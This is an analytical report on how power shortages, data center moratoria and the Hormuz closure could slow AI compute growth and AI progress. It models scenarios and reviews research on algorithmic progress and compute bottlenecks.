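Construction continued during the pause. Oracle said in September that it had received six of the eight buildings at Stargate's Abilene campus, which Epoch AI puts at 618 MW. Epoch estimates the last two came online around 1 November, though Kern notes Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Chevron is building a power plant for a Microsoft data center that won't use the grid. Several energy companies expect uncertainty about the grid to speed up demand for on-site generation, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry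 support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. These companies sell the equipment and fuel for on-site generation, so they have reason to be optimistic.

A longer stop in Texas would delay more capacity, but its effect worldwide would still be modest. If the United States builds half of the world's new AI capacity, Texas would account for about an eighth of the new capacity worldwide. Suppose the industry would otherwise grow from 30 to 60 GW in a year. If Texas added nothing and none of its projects moved elsewhere, the total would reach about 56 GW, so growth would fall from 100% to 87%. In practice the drop would be smaller, because some projects would move and others would open with their own power.

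Texas may soon have a longer stop. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. The legislature's session runs until May 2027, so the pause and the moratorium together could keep some projects waiting for about ten months.

The effect of Hinojosa's moratorium depends largely on whether it stops projects that already have permits. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy, which counts 25 GW under construction in Texas, another 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW at an earlier stage. One investor pointed to an interview in which Hinojosa said the moratorium would apply only to new permits. If so, nearly 30 GW could continue, and most of the loss to Texas would come towards the end of the decade. Still, in the days after the election, shares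 in the data center developer CoreWeave fell by almost 19% and Oracle's by 9%.

### Moratoria before and after the November elections

In the first attempt at a statewide data center moratorium, Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NY state pauses new large data center projects in US first* (2026).

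On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. It stopped issuing permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year, except where it had already accepted an application as complete. The operator Digital Realty said it expected investment to go to other states, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). In May, New York had more than 12 GW of large projects waiting for grid connections, including some that weren't data centers. By the time of the moratorium, legislatures in 14 states had considered bills to restrict data centers, but towns and counties had imposed most of the limits in force, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

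On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured greater limits. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a misleading headline, since many of the measures were not bans. Some apply only to sites above 25 MW, and some last only 180 days.

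State laws often protect projects that already have approval, so votes against data centers will mainly affect later ones. In Sunbury, Ohio, 78% of voters supported a ban on data centers above 25 MW, which blocks a $2 billion Amazon site. But Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that Amazon hadn't planned to start building until 2028, so it has time to look for another town. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centers to benefit, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

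Local votes matter less than what new governors decide. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who supported a data center moratorium, including Hinojosa in Texas and Amy Acton in Ohio. Their publication campaigns against data centers, and none of the six is certain to follow through. Still, within seven months of a veto in Maine, candidates who supported a moratorium had won in six states. The earlier stops in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin came from separate local shortages. American voters have the same complaints about electricity bills and water almost everywhere, so several states could close to new data centers at about the same time.

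### War closes the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This blocked about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG). On 10 April, Epoch AI predicted in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that if the closure lasted many more months, data center construction would slow in some places, but the war was unlikely to derail it.

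By then, natural gas prices had risen by around 70% in Europe and Asia but were stable in the United States. American LNG export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't outbid Americans for more gas. This protected the United States, which has the largest share of AI data centers.

Chip production seemed more exposed. TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, and Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas. But TSMC spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. Epoch thinks power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. A tenfold rise would bring TSMC's electricity bill to less than 30% of its revenue, and the company could cover the increase from its operating margin, which was above 50%.

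If Taiwan had to ration electricity, TSMC might be unable to buy enough at any price. Epoch expected the government to ration other businesses first, and the United States to help supply gas if chip production were in danger. The war also cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Epoch expected chipmakers to outbid other users for it.

Data centers already running in Europe and Asia would probably stay open too, since their electricity costs far less than the revenue their chips can generate. Planned sites are more vulnerable because their owners haven't yet paid for the building and chips. Epoch thought a 10 to 20% rise in total costs might end some of those projects.

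The Gulf states faced direct attacks as well as lost income. Iranian strikes hit non-AI data centers belonging to Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and disrupted Amazon's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, an OpenAI campus under construction that is supposed to reach 5 GW. Epoch thought companies would probably cancel or delay some Gulf projects, but doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. It was more concerned about funding from Gulf investors, who put tens of billions of dollars into AI each year, though total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

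Epoch's main prediction has held up so far. By November the New Carlisle site in Indiana had set a record for power, and the IEA still expects the world's data center capacity to double by 2030. Sites can't grow without chips, so the record suggests the war didn't stop chip production for long. But the record is a delayed indicator, because companies order chips many months in advance. Strong demand alone could explain this year's shortages of memory chips and chip packaging.

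The first six weeks show that a large gas shortage can leave American data centers almost untouched, but they don't test Epoch's whole forecast. A new record in Indiana doesn't show whether gas prices in Asia kept rising after April, whether Stargate UAE fell behind schedule, or how much faster the industry would have grown without the war. Epoch was also predicting the effects of a closure lasting many more months, so a shorter one would have been an easier test.

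### Clock speeds stopped rising, but computers kept improving

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 million steps per second (66 MHz) in 1993. By November 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz), so clock speeds had grown by about 40% a year. That year Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version, and in 2006 its best new desktop processor ran at less than 3 GHz. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 GHz for short periods, but they would have passed 3,000 GHz if clock speeds had kept growing at the old rate.

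Heat was the main reason. The heat from a given area of a chip is roughly proportional to

$$N \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors in that area, $C$ is the electrical charge each one stores per volt, $V$ is the voltage, and $f$ is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If every dimension shrinks by 30%, about twice as many transistors fit in the same area. $C$ and $V$ each fall by 30%, and the clock speed can rise by about 43%. The heat then stays almost the same:

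$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times 1.43 \approx 1$$

In the early 2000s engineers found they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, the factor of $0.7^2$ disappears and each generation of chips produces twice as much heat per unit of area. Fans and heat sinks couldn't keep up with that doubling for long.

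Manufacturers could still shrink transistors, so they used the extra space to put several processors on each chip. Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two processors, or cores, in 2005. Software developers then had to divide their programs into parts that could run at the same time. But if a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, adding cores can't make it more than ten times faster.

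Whether this was a halt or a slowdown depends on the measurement. Clock speed almost stopped rising. The speed of a single processor kept improving, but more slowly. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson put the improvement at 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and less than 4% a year by the late 2010s. For work that many processors could share, there was hardly any slowdown at first. The fastest supercomputer of November 2014 was almost 480 times as fast as that of November 2004, a gain of about 85% a year. (It also used several times as much electricity.)

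The power limit pushed manufacturers towards the kind of chip that AI now needs, even though it had looked like the end of fast progress in processors. Nvidia's H100, for example, runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4, but does thousands of calculations at once.

If the power supply for AI plateaued, much as clock speed did, more efficient chips would still add computing capacity. But the comparison is too optimistic in one respect. In 2005, anyone who needed more computing could buy more processors and use more electricity, but an AI company that can't get more electricity can't do this.

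### Growth had somewhere else to go

| Limit | How long it lasted | What allowed growth to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About four years until the first new awards | Sites in Johor |
| Amsterdam | One year, then stricter limits | Projects with approval |
| Dublin | About four years | Sites with existing contracts |
| Texas | Four months by early December 2026 | Construction already under way and on-site generation |
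| New York | Up to one year | Probably sites in other states |
| Processor clock speeds | About 20 years so far | More processors per chip |

None of the government or grid stops in the table required existing data centers to shut down. Projects that already had approval or a contract could often continue, which is why electricity use in Ireland kept growing long after the stop on new applicants began. Singapore and Ireland reopened to new projects with conditions or small allocations, so growth didn't immediately return to its old path.

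These cases are good evidence that a stop in one region has only a modest effect on the whole industry. They are much weaker evidence about a stop everywhere, because developers always had an alternative. Those who couldn't build in Singapore could go next door to Johor, and a company that can't build in New York can try dozens of other states. Even the Hormuz closure, which raised gas prices on two continents, largely did not affect American data centers. The limit on clock speeds affected every chipmaker, but it restricted the heat from each chip, so customers could still buy more chips.

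AI has also become much harder to relocate. Johor took about three years to attract its first gigawatt or so of projects, many of which still weren't running in 2024. A single AI campus can now need a gigawatt. If AI's power demand keeps doubling every year, it will be eight times as high after three years, so a new region that takes that long to develop would replace only a small part of what Texas or Virginia might have supplied.

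A closer test would be a shortage of transformers and turbines that held back every region, or an American moratorium that also covered on-site power. In either case, companies could still expand for a while by filling buildings they had already connected, as they did in Dublin. Once those were full, they would have no place like Johor to build in instead.

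## How much would AI progress slow under each scenario?

If AI companies couldn't get more power in any region, they could still use better chips, better algorithms and the computing capacity they now sell to customers. These could keep progress going for years, though probably much more slowly. There is little evidence on how much more slowly, and most of it concerns computing rather than electricity, so estimating the slowdown requires first converting each scenario from gigawatts into computing capacity.

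### Computing in the four scenarios

A fleet of chips does more work when it gets more power, or when newer chips do more with the same power:

$$\text{compute growth} = \text{power growth} \times \text{efficiency growth}$$

Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. Power for AI has recently grown by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 a year, depending on whether one counts the whole industry or the largest site, so 2.2 is a reasonable figure for the trend. The gradual scenario assumes that power grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is within the range implied by the IEA's forecast.

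| Scenario | Power growth per year | Computing growth per year | Computing after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29 times the start |
| Gradual slowdown | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6 times |
| Plateau | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 times |
| Sudden halt, a third of power lost | 0.67 at once, then 1.0 | 0.9 in the first year, then 1.4 | 1.8 times |

Over three years, the sudden halt ends up much closer to the plateau than the plateau is to the trend. Better chips multiply computing by 1.4 each year, which makes up for the lost third in about 14 months. From then on, the industry follows the plateau about 14 months late. If no running capacity is lost, the halt gives the same amount of computing as the plateau. After three years, the trend gives more than ten times as much computing as the plateau.

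The plateau figure assumes that owners steadily replace old chips with new ones, but they would be slow to do this while most of the fleet is new. If chips last six years and owners replace the oldest sixth of the fleet each year, measured by power use, computing capacity grows by only about 23% in the first year. Annual growth rises towards 40% as the fleet ages.

### Why progress might slow in proportion to computing

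One common measure of AI progress, as distinct from growth in computing, is a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures time horizons on software and research tasks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the time horizon to computing with two equations. The first is

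$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is the computing that goes into training, and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. The function $F$ can have almost any smooth shape.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} \times E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the computing spent on experiments, $\lambda$ is how much running more experiments helps, and $\beta$ is how much harder it gets to find new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run.

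Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. When experiments grow at a steady rate, this settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing $g$ for a growth rate,

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times g_E$$

In the long run, growth in computing for experiments limits how fast algorithmic efficiency ($A$) can grow. If that computing stops growing, the growth rate of $A$ gradually falls towards zero.

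The time horizon depends on both training compute and algorithms. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which it lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, they grow at the same rate, $g$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma \times (g_C + g_A) = \gamma \times \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times g$$

The last step uses data from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon and computing both grew at roughly constant rates. This implies that $\gamma$ was constant too, meaning each doubling of training compute lengthened the time horizon by the same percentage, however capable the model already was. If this continues to hold, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so if computing doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

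### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If $\gamma$ is constant, models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for every model size in its family. The models' training compute spans about four orders of magnitude.

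Most time horizons in the data are estimates based on scores on other benchmarks. The Llama data also include direct measurements on METR's tasks, made less carefully than METR's usual measurements. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, and it explained about 91% of the variation within each group of models (R² = 0.906).

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised the R squared to 0.949.

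This is decent support for a constant $\gamma$, but it comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and neither includes the most capable models of its time. It also covers only the effect of training compute. The claim that algorithms improve in proportion to experiments depends on the second equation, which we can't test with these models.

Two of the paper's checks indicate how much its assumptions matter. A curve that flattens at higher compute fits slightly better than the straight line (R² = 0.972), and with that curve a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing while compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

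### From 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its computing spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, computing grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that basis, they forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would suggest.

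At 80% reliability, models reach the one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer than at 50% reliability because models reach any given task length later at 80%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth. For the same reason, a power shortage that begins in 2028 would hardly affect the abilities that AI is about to reach, but could delay more distant ones by many years.

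The same rule gives a rough idea of the four power scenarios. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. Suppose that a four-month doubling goes with the trend in computing, 3.1 times a year. The doubling time in a plateau is then

$$4 \times \frac{\ln 3.1}{\ln 1.4} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

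The last column below shows how long AI would take to go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, about 4.4 doublings in task length.

| Scenario | Time horizon doubles every | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| Gradual slowdown | 7.5 months | Just under 3 years |
| Plateau | 13 months | 5 years |
| Sudden halt, a third of power lost | 13 months, after a delay of up to 14 months | 5–6 years |

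These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that better chips provide the full 40% a year when the plateau starts. At the 23% calculated above for the first year, the time horizon would take about 22 months to double.

Two of the paper's inputs are out of date. The four-year delay is based on the time horizon otherwise doubling about every seven months, its average from 2019 to 2025. The faster pace since 2023 brings every date forward. It also weakens the argument, which depends on both growth rates being constant. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, computing and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, but with a four-month doubling, the time horizon grows eightfold each year while computing roughly triples. Something else must have contributed, perhaps better training methods or AI's own help with research. If that contribution doesn't depend on more computing, a power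 shortage would slow progress less than the table suggests.

OpenAI's Stargate plan now requires power to grow about 2.5-fold every year until 2029, with no slowdown in 2028. If OpenAI builds all of it, the delays that Whitfill and colleagues project would start later and be shorter.

### What a tenfold cut would do

The proportional rule is about growth rates, so it is little help in predicting the effect of a sudden loss of computing. Simulations from 2026 estimated that effect in an extreme case, where a developer loses 90% of its research compute at once, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training. They used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research. In the median simulation, progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

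The comparison is with a developer whose computing stays at its old level. Relative to the recent trend of growing computing, a tenfold cut would slow progress more than sixfold, because even holding computing constant slows it.

A developer that loses power keeps the models it has already trained, because a trained model is a file of numbers. It can still run them on its remaining chips, improve them with further training, and use them for research. The simulations therefore treat capability as a stock that training adds to, and the power cut reduces only the rate at which the developer adds to it. Assuming that the developer had to retrain its best model with a tenth of the computing would overstate the damage. It would also be wrong to assume that new algorithms automatically improve existing models, because the developer has to use computing to apply them.

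Progress at first falls tenfold in the model, since new training adds to capability at a tenth of the old rate. It then recovers somewhat, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and every remaining chip achieves more. The slowdown settles at

$$N = \left(D \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the factor by which research effort falls and $\beta$ again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas never got harder to find, progress would slow only by $D$. If they got harder extremely fast, it would slow by the full factor of ten. The interviews and surveys behind the AI Futures Model suggest that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. With $D = 2.5$ and, say, $\beta = 1$, progress would become five times slower.

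A developer with less hardware needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, so it uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is why $N$ is larger than $D$.

None of the possible causes of a sudden cut is likely to take away nine tenths of the industry's power for long. By the same formula, if losing nine tenths slows progress by a factor of 3.5 to 8 compared with frozen computing, losing a third slows it by a factor of roughly 1.25 to 1.45. That is noticeable, but much less than the effect of growth in computing stopping.

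The effect of a freeze also depends on when it happens. In the AI Futures Model, with the settings that one of its developers prefers, AI can do all of an AI company's coding by 2030 if computing keeps growing. If computing for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves to March 2031, which is 2.2 years after the freeze instead of 1.2. The delay is shorter because by 2029 the company has already built most of the computing it needs for that milestone. However, the 2029 freeze also lengthens the time from fully automated coding to AI far beyond human ability, from 1.3 years to about four.

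A real plateau would slow AI less than either freeze, because better chips would keep adding computing capacity. The difference between the two dates is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of that slowdown.

### Can algorithms keep improving without more computing?

Much of the disagreement about a plateau is over whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in computing does. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it does. With $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95, the value they use in one check, algorithms become 2.9 times as efficient each year on the trend, but only 1.4 times in a plateau. If algorithms instead kept improving by 2.9 times a year in a plateau, the time horizon would double about every six months rather than every 13.

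*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest historical evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave a gain of less than ten times.

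Gundlach and colleagues then trained the same designs at several sizes and found that the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. The gain was 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They extended this pattern to the training runs of 2023 and added the benefit of a better balance between model size and data, which also grows with scale. In total, they accounted for a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from these two scale-dependent changes.

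A researcher with a small computer therefore benefited far less from the transformer than a company with a large data center. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including energy limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits may also make good ideas harder to recognise, because an improvement that matters in a huge training run can look useless in a small one.

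Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this conclusion. It reports a combined gain of about 3.5 times from three algorithmic improvements that work at any scale, compared with 10 to 50 times or more from advances that depend on large amounts of computing.

The historical pattern may not apply to a plateau that starts from today's computing. A developer whose computing stops growing can still use the large amount it has, so it keeps the scale-dependent gains it has already made and loses only those that larger runs would have brought. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Nor do the experiments extend to the methods that have recently mattered most. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's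 initial training.

The counterargument is that AI could do the research itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do all AI research improve software, and better software supplies more and better research labour. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If $r$ is greater than 1, progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, each improvement adds too little research effort to produce the next one as quickly, and progress slows. Even with $r$ above 1, the acceleration would end as software approached the limits of what the hardware can do.

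Tadepalli estimated in October 2026 whether recent progress is fast enough, with the amount of computing held fixed. AI has to improve in two ways. It must take over a growing share of research tasks, and it must need less and less computing for the tasks it already does. Tadepalli measures each as a return on research, with 1 as the threshold. The central estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45, comfortably above it. For efficiency, AI has recently improved by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale while research staff grew by 0.86, so the return is

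$$\frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

That is barely above the threshold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the range of inputs reflects how much published estimates disagree. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, compared with 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

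For a power shortage, the more important limitation is that Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. The model is about whether AI labour can replace human labour, and it counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. A power shortage would also limit the experiments those researchers could run. If their ideas had to wait for experiments, fast progress on both of Tadepalli's measures would not be enough.

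Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing as the relative cost of the two changed from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of computing with more research labour. If it is near 0, extra labour is almost useless without more computing.

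Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 from a model that counts raw compute, and about 0 from a model that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The same data therefore supports opposite conclusions. They had only 27 data points, and their data on research compute is very rough, since they assumed that every company always uses a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The two figures may define training differently, but it would be unwise to rely on either elasticity.

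The second model also gives some reason for optimism about a plateau. Experiments near the frontier have become more expensive because the largest models keep growing. If a power limit stopped that growth, the cost of each experiment would stop rising, and a company could run as many as before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself today. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return on research of about 1. Past scaling suggests that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises their measure of capability by about 6.5%. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least

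$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 15\%$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the first coding agents, based on what AI companies report about their engineers. At that level, the loop speeds up research but has only about 60% of the strength it would need to keep progress accelerating if computing and staff stopped growing. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. The estimate relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, which may be too generous.

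All of this evidence comes from years when computing was growing rapidly, and nobody has observed a leading AI company doing research for several years with a fixed number of chips. The studies of past algorithms and the 9% estimate both suggest that a plateau would slow software progress, and the lower end of Tadepalli's range is consistent with this. But if AI soon does most research and needs few large experiments, the 13-month doubling time in the plateau scenario could be far too long.

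### Moving computing from customers to research

A developer short of power can also give its researchers some of the chips that now serve customers. If a developer splits its computing equally among training, experiments and inference, as the industry roughly did in 2025, moving half of its inference chips to research raises the compute for training and experiments by 25%. If it stops serving customers altogether, that compute rises by 50%.

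In a plateau, 25% more computing is worth about eight months of chip improvements. On the recent trend, it would be worth less than three months, so the increase helps most when computing grows slowly. A developer that lost a third of its power could keep its research at full size, but only by giving up all of its customers.

The developer can do this only once, and it costs revenue. Customers may leave for a rival that still has capacity. In a shortage the remaining computing would sell for more, so the move would cost more just when it is most useful. A developer might still accept the loss for a while. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI developers get most of their money from investors rather than sales, and investors may care more about having the best model next year. A company with large debts is less able to accept the loss.

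Developers can also shift computing from experiments to final training runs. By the estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models. Doubling that share would take a ninth of the computing away from experiments. Raising it fivefold would take away almost half, and algorithms would then improve more slowly.

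AI systems that do research now use some of the chips that could otherwise run experiments or training. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on the size of that share at any company, so outsiders can't tell how much compute a developer could still move to experiments or training.

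Customers might notice a power shortage before researchers do. A developer that moves chips from serving customers to research would have to serve fewer people, charge more, or give worse answers by using less computing on each one. Its best internal model could keep improving while the AI that most people use got no better.

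## Which measurements would tell a slowdown from an approaching halt?

News of delays is weak evidence for either outcome, because projects run late both during a gradual slowdown and in the months before a sudden halt. Three other measurements are more useful: whether late projects eventually open, whether higher prices still bring in more power, and whether companies are holding chips they can't switch on.

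### How many projects are late?

In August 2026, the CNN journalist David Goldman reported in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* that the bank Goldman Sachs expects about half of the AI capacity scheduled to open by 2028 to open on time. Historically, about 72% of data center capacity did. The estimate was widely quoted that autumn. The Week's *Data centers* reported it as only half of planned data center capacity that "may actually come to fruition in the near term", which sounds as if developers will never build the other half. The estimate doesn't cover how much of the late capacity will open eventually.

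After the November elections, CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* put the bank's on-time estimate at 50 to 60%. It also reported that the bank expects US data center power demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or about 46% a year, which is clearly not a prediction of a halt.

Another common claim is that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW of data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2026 has been delayed or cancelled. According to Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, this began as a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate, which covered 140 projects. The July headline of *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) kept the uncertainty, saying the capacity "could be delayed". But ProLift, a crane and rigging company, wrote that research had "found" the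 delays and cancellations, which presents the forecast as an observed result.

Sightline's range for 2026 also looks less dramatic when compared with its 2025 figures. In 2025, 26% of announced capacity was delayed and another 10% started commercial operation later than planned. The total of 36% falls within the 2026 range.

Sightline's count of construction sites is more worrying. Only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction, and a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Unless some of the other 11 GW had already opened, about two thirds of the total would not open in 2026, which is worse than Sightline's own forecast. Developers have scheduled more than 25 GW for 2027 but are building less than 10 GW of it. David Goldman reports that JPMorgan similarly found work had not begun on about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. A site that broke ground in August 2026 and took 18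 months would open in February 2028, so much of that capacity will probably be late.

### How can delays and rapid growth both be true?

While the press was reporting these delays, the capacity of the large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite had grown from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware. An IEA web page gives a lower rate, with capacity more than tripling in 18 months. The periods differ, and the agency may have added sites to its list, but capacity doubled in less than a year at either rate.

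Capacity can grow quickly even if developers miss half of their targets, as long as the targets are high enough. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW due in 2026 doesn't open on time, 8 to 11 GW still will. AI capacity in the United States was roughly 15 GW at the end of 2025, so it would grow by about 53 to 75% in a year, even without any late projects from 2025. If only the 5 GW under construction opened, it would grow by about a third.

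To see what happens when more projects open late, suppose that the capacity due to open doubles every year, that every late project opens exactly one year late, and that the share opening on time falls from 72% to 50% in the third year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due to open, in GW | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Share on time | 72% | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| Opened on time | 7.2 | 14.4 | 20 | 40 |
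| Opened a year late | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Total opened | 8.6 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 60 |

New capacity grows by only 49% in the third year, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of an approaching halt. In the fourth year it more than doubles, because the delayed projects open. The industry opens 13% less capacity that year than it would have if projects had stayed as punctual as before. For growth to keep slowing, delays would have to keep getting longer or planned capacity would have to stop doubling.

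In a halt, the late projects would not open, so the fourth row is the one to watch. Goldman Sachs's estimate doesn't cover it. If most of the capacity that missed 2026 opens in 2027, the delays probably weren't signs of an approaching halt.

The IEA's forecasts fit a slowdown better than a halt. *Key questions on energy and AI* (June 2026) said the agency's central forecast of data center electricity demand in 2030 was still close to its 2025 forecast, although spending on data centers had risen sharply. The IEA explained that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply had held the forecast down.

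### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, Oracle's data center campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, is the clearest public example of buildings waiting for electricity. It is part of OpenAI's Stargate and is due to open in 2028. The campus would draw 2.45 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the roughly 9 GW planned for Stargate's American sites.

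The campus is supposed to make its own electricity with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into power without burning it. It lacks both the pipeline to supply the gas and the state air quality permit the fuel cells require. Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the pipeline had been delayed from August 2026 to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route.

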